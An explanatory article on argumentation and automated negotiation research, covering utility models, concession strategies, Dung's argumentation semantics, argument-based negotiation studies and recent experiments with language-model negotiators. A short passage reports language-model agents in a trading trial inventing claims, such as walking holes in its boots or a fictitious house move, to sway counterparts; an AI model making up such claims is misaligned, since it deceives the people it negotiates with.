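# Argumentation and automated negotiation as research areas of the AAMAS conference

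## What the two areas study, and how conflicting arguments are evaluated

Argumentation and automated negotiation are areas of research on multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs (agents) that share an environment and make their own decisions. An agent acts for itself or for a principal, such as a firm or a customer, and has its own information and goals. Agents therefore come into conflict when one holds a belief that another denies, or when one needs a low price and another needs a high one. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) defines negotiation as the process by which a group of agents reach an agreement that all of them can accept. Argumentation means weighing reasons for a conclusion against reasons for rejecting it. A single agent may do this to make up its mind, or several may do it in dialogue.

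Argumentation and negotiation have been closely linked from the start. In *Special issue on argumentation in multi-agent systems*, Atkinson, Cerutti and colleagues trace argumentation among software agents back to Katia Sycara's 1988 paper "Resolving goal conflicts via negotiation". They class argumentation with markets and voting as one of several ways to deal with differences between agents. Markets and votes mostly take the participants' beliefs and preferences as given, whereas an argument may change them.

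The field's main conference is AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems. According to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), it merged the AGENTS and ICMAS conferences with the ATAL workshop and first met in Bologna in 2002. For the 2026 edition in Paphos, Cyprus, the programme committee reviewed 1,359 submissions and accepted 338 as full papers.

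AAMAS's *Main Track*, the 2026 call for papers, lists negotiation and argumentation under three areas. "Bargaining and Negotiation" is under game theory, beside auctions and voting, and "Argumentation" is under representation and reasoning, beside logics and ontologies. The two appear together only in the area on coordination, organisations, institutions, norms and ethics, as "Agreement Technologies: Negotiation and Argumentation". Argumentation is a small subject at the conference. The whole area of representation and reasoning drew 97 submissions in 2026, compared with 385 for learning, and AAMAS's *Overview Program* has one session with argumentation in its title.

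The subject also had its own annual workshop at AAMAS, Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems (ArgMAS), from 2004 until 2015. By the workshop's own count, the early editions attracted between 20 and 33 people. By 2015, according to Atkinson and colleagues, researchers on computational argumentation had their own conference, COMMA, and a journal, and the organisers closed the workshop.

### Bargaining with offers alone

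Take a buyer and a seller who have to settle the price of a machine part and its delivery date. These are the issues, and an offer names one value for each of them. The usual model of what each side wants, which *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) sets out in general form, is a weighted sum. Each agent gives issue *j* a weight w_j, so that its weights add up to 1, and has a function V_j that turns every possible value of the issue into a score between 0 and 1. The agent's utility, a number that says how much it values an outcome, is then

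U(v_1, …, v_m) = w_1·V_1(v_1) + … + w_m·V_m(v_m).

Suppose that the price can be 80, 90 or 100 euros and delivery can take one, two or three weeks. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery, and gives the scores 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three prices, from lowest to highest, and to the three dates, from earliest to latest. The seller has a full workshop and cares more about time. Its weights are 0.4 for price and 0.6 for delivery, and its scores run the opposite way. The nine possible contracts have these utilities, the buyer's before the seller's:

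| Price | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 euros | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
| 90 euros | 0.65 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.80 |
| 100 euros | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

Splitting the difference on both issues gives each side 0.50. If the buyer waits three weeks and pays only 80 euros, the buyer gets 0.70 and the seller 0.60, so both do better. This contract is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other contract would make one side better off without making the other worse off. An agent's reservation value is the lowest utility at which it will still agree to a deal. If that value is 0.55 for both agents, this is the only one of the nine contracts they would both accept. Neither agent can look it up in the table, because each knows only its own utilities.

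Negotiating agents have to search for an agreement by exchanging offers under a protocol, a set of rules for which messages an agent may send and when. In alternating offers, the standard protocol for two parties, one side proposes and the other accepts, makes a counter-offer or ends the negotiation. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the common extension to larger groups, in which any agent may accept the most recent offer or replace it with a new one.

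The theory of alternating offers goes back to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises his 1982 result that, if both sides lose something by delay, the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing at any stage. The deal is essentially the one that John Nash had derived from axioms in 1950. Jennings and colleagues object that game-theoretic models often assume that agents know every possible deal and can compute the best move without using time or resources, and neither assumption holds for the buyer and seller above.

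Builders of practical agents have therefore relied on simpler rules for giving ground. An influential family of them comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. In the version that *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes, concession depends on time through the function α(t) = t^(1/β), where β sets the shape of the curve. Let t run from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and read α as the share of the distance that the agent has travelled from its opening demand to its reservation value. An agent that opens by demanding a utility of 1 and has reservation value *r* then demands, at time t,

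1 − (1 − r)·t^(1/β).

With r = 0.55 and β = 1, the demand falls in a straight line and reaches 0.775 halfway through the available time. At that point, an agent that holds out with β = 0.2 still demands about 0.99, while one with β = 5 demands about 0.61. The buyer in the example will propose the contract worth 0.70 only when its demand has fallen that far, which happens after 13 per cent of the time if β is 5, 67 per cent if β is 1, and 92 per cent if β is 0.2. Holding out keeps an agent from conceding too much to an opponent who would have settled for less, but if both agents hold out, they may find the deal too late.

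A protocol can also build concession into the rules. In the monotonic concession protocol of Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, which Jennings and colleagues use as their example, both agents make a proposal in every round. Unless the proposals overlap, each agent must either concede or repeat its proposal, and if both repeat, the negotiation ends without a deal. Under one strategy for this protocol, the Zeuthen strategy, the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concedes next, by just enough that the other agent then has more to lose. Two agents that follow this strategy reach a Pareto-efficient deal. But an agent can gain by departing from it at the last step, and the number of utility calculations in each round grows exponentially.

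In all these schemes, an agent that rejects an offer reveals little about why. When the seller refuses one-week delivery, the buyer doesn't learn that the workshop is full. Argumentation-based negotiation is meant to provide this information by having agents exchange reasons as well as offers. Agents may change their beliefs or preferences as a result. This approach requires a way to determine which reasons withstand objections.

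### Arguments and attacks

An agent can judge an offer against its reservation value. An argument is harder to judge, because it may face objections that themselves face objections. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, found a way to decide which arguments to accept by looking only at which arguments attack which others.

Dung's opening example is a dispute between two people, whose countries are at war, about why their governments are not negotiating. The first speaker says that the second speaker's government is blocking talks because it does not recognise the first speaker's government (argument i1). The second speaker replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise the second speaker's government either (argument a). The first speaker then says that the second speaker's government is a terrorist government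 (argument i2). The example relies on the common-sense rule that whoever causes a state of affairs is responsible for it unless the act was justified. Under this rule, i1 and a put the blame on opposite sides, so they attack each other. Argument i2 attacks a because it offers a justification for withholding recognition, and no argument attacks i2.

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of these attacks. Formally it is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is the set and "attacks" is a relation between its members. Here AR = {i1, a, i2}, and the relation contains the pairs (i1, a), (a, i1) and (i2, a). Dung then defines which arguments an agent can hold together:

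- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument A is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. In plain words, S defends A.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.

In the quarrel, the set {i1} is admissible because i1 attacks its only attacker. The sets {i2}, {i1, i2} and, trivially, the empty set are also admissible. The set {a} is not, because i2 attacks a and a does not attack i2.

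Admissibility is a minimum standard that even the empty set meets. An extension is a set of arguments that an agent can reasonably accept together, and the three main kinds differ in strictness. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so no argument is left undecided. The grounded extension is the most cautious of the three, and Dung defines it by a procedure.

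The procedure uses what Dung calls the characteristic function, F. Given a set S, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set, which can defend only arguments that need no defence. In the quarrel that is i2 alone:

F(∅) = {i2}.

Now apply F to the result. Argument i2 stays in, and i1 joins it, because its attacker a now faces an attack from i2. Argument a stays out, because nothing in the set attacks i2. So

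F({i2}) = {i1, i2}.

Applying F again gives F({i1, i2}) = {i1, i2}, so the process has reached a fixed point, and this set is the grounded extension. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so the process can only add arguments, and with finitely many arguments it must stop. Every framework therefore has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty.

In this example {i1, i2} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one, so the first speaker wins under each of these definitions. The calculation agrees with the old saying with which Dung begins, that whoever has the last word laughs best.

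Every framework also has at least one preferred extension. The proof uses the lemma that if an admissible set defends another argument, the set remains admissible when that argument is added. Suppose the new argument conflicted with a member of the set. If the member attacked the new argument, the set would have to attack that member to defend the new argument. If the new argument attacked the member, the set would have to attack the new argument to defend the member, and then attack one of its own members to defend the new argument. Either way the set would attack itself, which an admissible set cannot do. So an agent can start from any admissible set, even the empty one, and keep enlarging it until it reaches a preferred extension.

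### When the answers differ

One step earlier in the quarrel, the only arguments are i1 and a, which attack each other, and nothing breaks the tie. Researchers on reasoning have long used this pattern as a test case, called the Nixon diamond. Nixon was a Republican, and so presumably not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist. Each argument defends itself and so forms an admissible set on its own, which gives two preferred extensions, both of them stable. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, which leaves the procedure for building it with no argument to start from. A reasoner who uses preferred extensions may accept either argument, while one who uses the grounded extension draws no conclusion.

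A late argument can also restore a deadlock. Suppose the second speaker had answered i2 with evidence that the charge of terrorism is false (argument b). Because b has no attacker, it enters the grounded extension and defeats i2, so i1 and a are deadlocked again. There are two preferred extensions, {b, i1} and {b, a}. The second speaker spoke last but has not won, because b removes the support for i1 without defeating i1 itself.

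Larger disputes combine such ties. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning … 25 years later*, an editorial on the theory's anniversary, works through a medical case. Guidelines recommend one drug (A), and a recent trial favours another (B). Some experts consider the trial's evidence insufficient (C), while others consider it sufficient (D). A and B attack each other, as do C and D, and C attacks B. The preferred extensions are {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, and the grounded extension is empty again. An agent that must prescribe a drug can learn from this which combinations of views are coherent, and that the second drug is defensible only together with D, but not which drug to give. Two of the three extensions contain A, but this does not indicate how probable A is, because the framework includes no information about the likelihood of any view.

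The grounded extension is cautious enough that it can leave out an argument that every preferred extension contains. For example, two arguments can be added to the Nixon diamond. The first, that Nixon had no firm view on war, is attacked by both of the original arguments. The second, that Nixon's view on war mattered to voters, is attacked only by the first. Whichever side of the diamond an agent takes, it rejects the first new argument and accepts the second, so both preferred extensions contain the second. The grounded extension is still empty, because an argument that is itself in dispute does not count as a defender.

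A stable extension may not exist. The smallest case is a single argument that attacks itself. The only conflict-free set is then the empty set, which is the preferred and the grounded extension, but it is not stable because it does not attack the argument outside it. Many logic programming researchers had taken the lack of a stable solution as a sign of a mistake in the knowledge base. Dung disagrees and gives a matchmaking example in which three people each love the next in a circle, so any couple among them will break up when a preferred partner becomes available. The description is correct, but the situation it describes has no stable solution. A preferred extension still picks out the couples elsewhere who can stay together. I find this persuasive for the circle of three, but less so for an argument that attacks itself.

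Dung leaves open a related case in which an argument attacks both itself and a second argument. The only preferred extension is empty, although one could well argue that a self-defeating argument should not prevent the second from being accepted.

All these differences can arise only when the attacks between arguments form a loop or an endless chain. Dung proves that a framework with neither has a single extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable, so cautious and bold reasoning give the same result.

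### Reach and omissions

Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments. The theory is widely used because its definitions therefore apply to any things that can conflict with one another. A logic program with two rules can do the evaluation: an argument is acceptable unless something defeats it, and an acceptable argument defeats whatever it attacks.

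Much of the 1995 paper shows that older theories are special cases of its framework. Several come from nonmonotonic reasoning, the study of inferences that new information can overturn. The solutions of Raymond Reiter's default logic, which draws conclusions from rules that hold in the absence of contrary evidence, correspond to stable extensions. John Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning corresponds to the grounded extension, provided that each argument has finitely many attackers.

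Dung links argumentation to the theory of games in which players form coalitions. He treats each possible division of the gains as an argument, and one division attacks another if some coalition could enforce the first and all the coalition's members would get more from it. The solutions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for such games are then exactly the stable extensions. Both men expected every such game to have a solution, but a ten-person game later turned out to have none. Dung proposes replacing stable extensions with preferred extensions, which always exist.

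Dung concedes that nobody can formally prove a theory of this kind correct, and supports it with these correspondences instead. They are good evidence that the older formalisms share a common core, but much weaker evidence about how people argue, which Dung also set out to explain. Dung further concludes from the link with games that "there is no negotiation without argumentation", since a proposed solution needs a justification. This is too strong as a description of software, because the buyer and seller above can agree on a contract without giving each other any reasons.

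By the time of the anniversary editorial, the paper had more than 4,000 citations and had received a Classic Paper Award from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Dung's theory leaves out the internal structure of arguments, so a person or another program has to specify which arguments attack which. Much of the later research adds this structure. In assumption-based argumentation, for example, arguments are deductions from assumptions, and one argument attacks another by supporting the contrary of one of its assumptions.

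Dung's framework also doesn't give arguments strengths. A rumour and a laboratory result count equally if their attacks form the same pattern, though Dung noted that some attacks may be more "deadly" than others. Researchers have since added preferences, numerical weights and a relation of support. This work continues at AAMAS. Ntumba's *Papers from the Department of Computing accepted to International Conference* describes a 2026 paper that calculates how the initial strengths of arguments would have to change to alter their final ranking. Another 2026 paper it describes derives initial strengths from simple statements of preference, so that users need not invent numbers.

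The framework also does not represent who makes each argument. In the quarrel, i1 and i2 come from the same person, but the calculation would be the same if they came from two different people. It starts from a complete list of arguments, whereas in a real dispute each agent knows only some of them and may withhold one that would hurt its case. Agents that argue with each other therefore need a protocol as much as agents that trade offers do.

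## Negotiating with reasons as well as offers

*On Argumentation-Based Negotiation* (Jennings, Parsons and colleagues, 1998) describes negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements. An agent whose offer is refused without explanation does not know how close it is to a deal or what to offer next. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004), a survey of the field, gives the example of a labour dispute. A union rejects management's pension plan because the offer did not include shorter working hours. Management does not know this and proposes a different pension plan. If the union had explained its objection, management would not have spent time on pensions.

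Trading offers also doesn't change an agent's preferences, even when they depend on false beliefs. Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, give the example of a car buyer who values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12, and would pay 10 for either a Volvo or a Toyota. The buyer believes that the Volvo offers only safety and the Toyota only cheap parts, so it expects a utility of 18 − 10 = 8 from the Volvo and 12 − 10 = 2 from the Toyota. In the example, Toyotas are just as safe, so the Toyota is actually worth 18 + 12 − 10 = 20. The buyer will keep pursuing the Volvo however long the two sides trade prices, but switches to the Toyota once the seller mentions the safety tests.

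The example continues with a Honda that is safe, has cheap parts and costs only 8, which makes it worth 22 to the buyer. The seller wants to clear old Toyota stock, and points out that a new tax cut saves the buyer 3 on a locally built car. This raises the Toyota's value to 23, and the buyer takes it. Everything the seller says is true and the buyer gains from it, but the seller chooses which facts to mention based on its interests.

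### The picture and the mirror

In *Negotiation through argumentation* (1996), Parsons and Jennings worked out how two software agents could negotiate by exchanging arguments. They define a proposal as a possible solution to the agents' problem, a critique as a response that indicates which parts of the proposal are unacceptable, and a counter-proposal as an alternative that suits the responding agent better.

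In one example, two home-improvement agents negotiate. Agent 1 wants to hang a picture and has the picture, a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. Agent 2 wants to hang a mirror and has the mirror and a nail, but no hammer. Agent 1 proposes to hang the picture with its own hammer and Agent 2's nail. As its argument, it sends every step of the plan, along with the facts and rules that support it.

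Agent 2 learns from the proposal that Agent 1 has a hammer. It can now plan to hang the mirror using that hammer and its own nail. The nail would then be unavailable, which contradicts a premise of Agent 1's plan, and Agent 2 sends this back as a critique. Agent 1 now knows about the mirror. It also knows that a screw will hold a mirror, which Agent 2 does not know. It makes a counter-proposal to hang the picture with the nail and the mirror with the screw. Agent 2 finds no argument against this and accepts.

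An objection undercuts an argument if it denies a premise, as Agent 2's does, and rebuts the argument if it denies the conclusion. The agents use this distinction to judge how serious an objection is. The proposer may be able to repair a plan after an undercutting objection, but needs a completely new proposal after a rebuttal.

Offers alone would probably not have produced this deal. If Agent 1 had offered only its screw for the nail, Agent 2 would have refused because, as far as it knew, a screw was useless for hanging mirrors.

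The example works partly because the agents are obliging. Parsons, Carles Sierra and Jennings extended the system in 1998. According to the survey by Rahwan and colleagues, an agent in that version must grant any request it cannot construct an argument against, so it gives away whatever it does not need. A self-interested agent might want something in return. Parsons and McBurney (2002), in *Argumentation-based dialogues for agent co-ordination*, later concluded that the 1996 system was closer to joint deliberation, mixed with persuasion, than to negotiation.

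Sarit Kraus, Katia Sycara and Amir Evenchik designed agents that support their requests with promises and threats. Both can take the same logical form, "if you do this, I will do that", which is a promise if the other agent wants "that" to happen and a threat if it doesn't. Researchers in this field call both arguments, because they use the word for any information that justifies an agent's position or may change another agent's. This is much broader than Dung's use. For example, a threat may give an agent a good reason to sign a contract without being evidence that the contract is good.

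### Messages, commitments and choices

An exchange of offers needs only messages to propose, accept and reject. For arguing, Parsons and McBurney use four basic messages: assert, accept, challenge and question. Suppose the buyer of the machine part proposes delivery in one week. The seller rejects this and asserts that it cannot deliver so soon. The buyer challenges the assertion, asking for the seller's grounds, and the seller asserts that its workshop is full. The buyer can accept this, assert something that contradicts it, or ask about another matter, such as when the workshop will be free.

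Each agent also has a commitment store, a public record of the claims it has asserted or accepted. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who used it in 1970 to analyse disputes between people. Challenges and questions add nothing to the store. Either agent can build arguments from its own knowledge and from the other's store. For example, once the seller has said that its workshop is full, the buyer can use this to argue for a discount on a late delivery.

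Commitments need not be sincere, as Hamblin stressed. Nobody can fully verify what a program believes, but other agents can check whether its statements are consistent and ask for the reasons behind them. Deciding when an agent may take a commitment back is harder, and Rahwan and colleagues list this among the open problems. One protocol they describe avoids part of the difficulty by using one message for a non-binding willingness to sell and another for a binding agreement to sell.

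Rules can also govern what an agent may assert. In Parsons and McBurney's system, a "confident" agent asserts anything for which it has an argument. A "careful" agent also requires that it have no stronger argument for the opposite, and a "thoughtful" agent asserts only what survives all the attacks it knows of. Three similar attitudes, from credulous to sceptical, govern what an agent accepts. Parsons and McBurney prove that a dialogue about a plan always ends, because the agents have finitely many arguments. If both agents are thoughtful and sceptical and they agree on a plan, the plan is acceptable to both. However, a proposer who meets an objection must produce a new plan rather than defend the old one, so a dialogue may fail even when the proposer has a good answer.

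Within these rules, an agent has to generate arguments, select one to send and evaluate those it receives. Generating arguments is easiest when the agent has a plan, since its steps explain why the agent needs the nail. Selection matters when several arguments would work, as when a manager who wants a project finished early could either promise a raise or threaten dismissals. The 1998 paper by Jennings and colleagues warns that constant threats may bring short-term gains but work badly with partners the agent will meet again.

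An agent evaluating an argument has to consider both whether the argument is sound, for which it can use Dung's definitions, and what it would gain or lose by agreeing. The agents of Kraus and colleagues check whether a request conflicts with their own intentions, score the argument between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is, and compare the utility of accepting with that of refusing. According to the survey, it is unclear how the agents use these three results to reach a decision.

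### How an argument changes which offers are acceptable

Leila Amgoud, Yannis Dimopoulos and Pavlos Moraitis proposed a tighter connection at AAMAS in 2007. They gave each agent an argumentation system that ranks the offers, so a new argument can change the ranking. *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2011) builds on this work and explains the mechanism in detail.

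The agents have practical arguments, which support offers, and epistemic arguments, which support beliefs. Practical arguments for different offers attack each other, since the agents can choose only one offer. An epistemic argument can attack a practical one by undermining a belief it depends on. Practical arguments cannot attack epistemic ones, which rules out wishful thinking. Each agent also ranks arguments by strength, and an attack fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacking argument.

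The agent then computes the extensions of this framework. An offer is acceptable if at least one extension contains an argument for it. It is rejected if it has supporting arguments but none of them is in any extension. Offers with no supporting arguments rank between acceptable and rejected offers.

Suppose two professors have to hire a researcher. The first prefers Carla, and the second prefers John because he works on the second professor's topic (argument J). With J as the only argument, the second professor's extension is {J}, so John is acceptable and Carla has no support. The first professor replies that Carla has the better publication record and has recently done interesting work on the same topic (argument C). J and C attack each other. If the second professor considers C stronger, the attack from J fails, the only extension is {C}, and John is rejected.

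A fact can have the same effect without supporting any candidate. Suppose the second professor had considered J stronger than C, but then learned that John was about to change topics (argument F). F defeats J, so J no longer keeps C out of the extension, which becomes {F, C}. In both cases the ranking of candidates changes while the professor's view of which arguments are stronger stays fixed, and agents in this model cannot argue about that view.

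### When arguing improves the outcome

Amgoud and Vesic use this model to ask when arguing helps. They call an offer a local solution if both agents find it acceptable at some step of the dialogue. An offer is an ideal solution if each agent, using its own ranking of arguments by strength, would find it acceptable given all the arguments that the two agents had at the start.

If the agents exchange no arguments, their rankings of the offers never change. So if no offer is acceptable to both at the start, exchanging offers alone cannot lead to a local solution, and the agents will also miss any ideal solution. They may still reach a deal through concessions, but at least one of them will then have accepted an offer it does not find acceptable in this sense. If an ideal solution exists, there is a dialogue with arguments in which it becomes a local solution, because each agent can send every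 argument that the other lacks. Both then judge the offers by A₁ ∪ A₂, and by definition both find the ideal solution acceptable.

Amgoud and Vesic conclude that arguing can improve the quality of an outcome and never lowers it. This depends on what they mean by quality. If a buyer is about to agree on a house with two bathrooms and then learns that it uses a great deal of energy, the deal may collapse. Amgoud and Vesic count this as no loss, because it is better to withdraw than to buy under a false impression. That is reasonable from the buyer's point of view, but someone who measures success by the number of agreements would count it as a failure.

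The theorem also shows only that a successful dialogue exists, not that two particular agents will have it. Halfway through an exchange, an agent may have heard the case for an offer but not the objection to it. Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney prove that arguing can leave agents worse off, because they may start with a correct ranking of two contracts and finish with a wrong one. Whether this happens depends on how well the agents reason, how much time they have and whether they try to deceive each other. The two results are compatible because Amgoud and Vesic measure quality by what the agents would choose after sharing everything, while Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney measure it by what the contracts are actually worth.

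### Simulations

Arguing also takes time and computation, and an agent that meets a refusal can often go elsewhere. In *Is it worth arguing?*, Karunatillake and Jennings simulated a market to find out when arguing is better. Each of the 75 agents had one of three skills and a 50-step task that required all three, so they had to buy services from one another. Completing a task earned £10,000 on average, and each step of delay reduced the reward by a fixed fraction, £50 for a £10,000 task.

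A buyer that argued could make several proposals to the same seller. A seller that refused explained that it was busy or named its minimum price, and might suggest other time slots. A buyer that evaded made a single offer at the highest price it could pay, and moved on to another seller if that failed. If every attempt failed, either kind of buyer delayed its task by one step. The researchers varied the number of agents that each agent knew for each skill from 1 to 25, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

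When each agent knew only one supplier of each skill, the penalties for delay across the whole market came to £394,250 with evasion and £213,487 with arguing. That is about 53 and 28 per cent of the £750,000 or so that the tasks were worth. Arguing lost this advantage as agents gained more contacts, and constant evasion overtook constant arguing once each agent knew between four and six suppliers of each skill. When all the agents knew one another, the results were as follows:

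| Strategy | Total penalties | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Always evade | £21,689 | 33,837 |
| Evade, and argue only with the last supplier | £15,801 | 28,500 |
| Argue with the first supplier, then evade | £14,874 | 38,608 |
| Always argue | £24,919 | 51,425 |

Constant arguing was the worst of these strategies on both measures, but a little arguing was better than none. There was also much less to gain or lose when suppliers were plentiful, since even the largest total in the table is little more than 3 per cent of the rewards.

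Part of the disadvantage of arguing comes from a rule in the simulation that let sellers break a contract for free when somebody offered more. Buyers that argued obtained lower prices, so their contracts were easier to outbid than those of buyers that evaded, which had already offered their maximum. Arguing might do better if sellers had to pay to break a contract.

The comparison also mixes the effect of giving reasons with that of making repeated offers. Karunatillake and Jennings separated the two, at least for the number of messages, by running the same strategies with all agents in contact and sellers that gave no reasons or alternatives. The agents then needed more messages, especially when they argued all the time. This is the study's clearest evidence that reasons themselves save effort. However, the simulation assumed that agents were truthful, and a seller that reveals its real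 minimum price greatly weakens its bargaining position.

In another approach, agents reveal what they want a resource for. In the earlier example, Agent 2 would say that it wants to hang a mirror, instead of only refusing to give up its nail. Rahwan, Philippe Pasquier, Sonenberg and Frank Dignum studied this in 2007 by extending a bargaining protocol so that agents could share their goals as well as exchange resources. According to Amgoud and Vesic's summary, sharing goals may increase the utility of the outcome.

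### Letting utility choose and arguments check

Reasons are less helpful for trade-offs. A buyer may have strong arguments for both a low price and early delivery, but these don't establish how much more to pay for earlier delivery. *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation* (2025) therefore uses utilities to determine which offer an agent makes, and arguments to test whether the offer is consistent with both sides' beliefs, which may include ethical, social or legal principles.

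An agent that is about to make an offer proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates the other side's preferences from the offers so far. If the other agent keeps the same delivery date from one offer to the next, delivery probably matters to it.
2. It calculates the utility it should demand at this point, using a concession rule that depends on time.
3. Among the contracts that give it this utility, it chooses the one that it thinks the other side will like best.
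4. It checks the contract against its own beliefs. Each term, such as the price or the colour of a car, needs a supporting argument, and at least one extension must contain all these arguments together.
5. It checks the contract against what it knows of the other agent's beliefs. If the supporting arguments would fail there, it looks for further arguments that could defend them.
6. If the contract passes, it sends the offer with the arguments. If not, it sets the contract aside and tries the next one.

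The recipient adds any arguments supporting the offer to its own beliefs. If the offer gives it too little utility, it refuses without giving reasons. If the utility is sufficient but the supporting arguments conflict with its beliefs, it refuses and explains why. The proposer learns from the explanation and can return to a contract it had set aside if new arguments have made it defensible.

The researchers ran 100 negotiations over two issues and 100 over three, with three to five possible values for each issue. They compared agents that argued with Atlas3, an existing agent that uses the same concession formula but no arguments. The agents that argued reached agreement in 67 per cent of the two-issue negotiations and 64 per cent of the three-issue ones, while Atlas3 reached agreement in 94 and 100 per cent. When the researchers counted only agreements consistent with both agents' beliefs,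 the Atlas3 figures fell to 40 and 29 per cent.

They defend this second count by arguing that people would probably reject a deal that violates their principles. That is a good reason if the beliefs represent laws, because an illegal contract is worth little however much utility it would otherwise provide. If the beliefs represent milder opinions, an agent might prefer an imperfect contract to none, so the first count is more relevant.

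Even so, the second count favours the new method. The agents that argued could agree only on a contract consistent with their beliefs, while the Atlas3 agents had no information about beliefs and met this criterion only by chance. The arguing agents could also change their beliefs during the negotiation, so a contract that conflicted with them at the start could count as consistent by the end. *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation* presents this as an advantage of arguing, which it is if the new beliefs are better founded. But persuading an agent to drop a belief could do harm if that belief was a legal constraint.

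The experiment therefore shows that agents that ignore beliefs often make deals that violate them, but it does not show how much exchanging arguments contributes. To measure that, one could give the Atlas3 agents the same beliefs and let each refuse any contract that conflicts with its own, without explaining why. Any remaining difference in consistent agreements would be better evidence for the value of arguing.

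## Bargaining between agents built on language models

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), researchers enter programs that bargain with each other over contracts with several issues. These programs, like the buyer and seller of the machine part, have predefined utility functions, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) points out. They exchange structured offers, and the organisers can score a negotiation by applying both utility functions to the final contract. A program cannot mistake a remark for an offer, and nothing the other side sends can change its utility function.

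A language-model agent, whose decisions and messages come from a large language model, usually has no such function. Its principal states the goals in a prompt, perhaps "sell the desk for at least 80 dollars, and be friendly", and the agent negotiates in ordinary prose. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that ordinary prose brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were meant to prevent. A price mentioned in a chat may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a comment on the market.

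The agents of Parsons and McBurney could assert only claims for which they had an argument, but a language-model agent can assert anything, and nothing checks the reasons it gives. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which such agents traded the belongings of the company's employees. One agent, whose owner had told it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, haggled over a bicycle by claiming that it had walked holes in its boots. Another made up a house move to explain a late reply.

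### Bargaining measured against an equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in a setting where theory predicts what rational agents would do. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), and the seller considers the two equally likely. The best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low, which leaves an expected profit of about $2,160 or $960 to divide. A buyer with high demand may therefore gain by pretending that demand is low.

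The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds and can add messages. Each round of delay multiplies each side's profit by its discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first. The prompts include the payoff formulas and both discount factors, but no instructions on how to play.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs by the rules of probability when it sees the other's offers. If the buyer opens, the two sides agree in the first round. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts at once, while one with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in the second round. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

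Liang and Xu first had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with copies of themselves. They sorted the models into three tiers by capability:

| Tier | Rounds | Share of possible profit | Share after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
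| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

More capable models found better contracts but took longer, and discounting for delay cancelled their advantage. The discount may penalize delay too heavily, since a round between two programs takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test.

The failures in the last column are more worrying, because the prompts told the agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money. Nearly all of them came from the two models without reasoning capability. GPT-4o-mini was involved in a loss-making contract in 36.2 per cent of its negotiations, usually because the buyer overestimated its revenue. A few lines of ordinary code could catch these errors before an agent signs.

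Liang and Xu then paired the three providers' flagships with one another. Each model's average share of the profit depended on its role:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-Max was a poor seller but did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer, so no single ranking covers both roles. The ranking was clearer within one family, where GPT-5.2 kept 64.8 per cent of the profit when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52.3 per cent when buying from it. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change as providers update their models.

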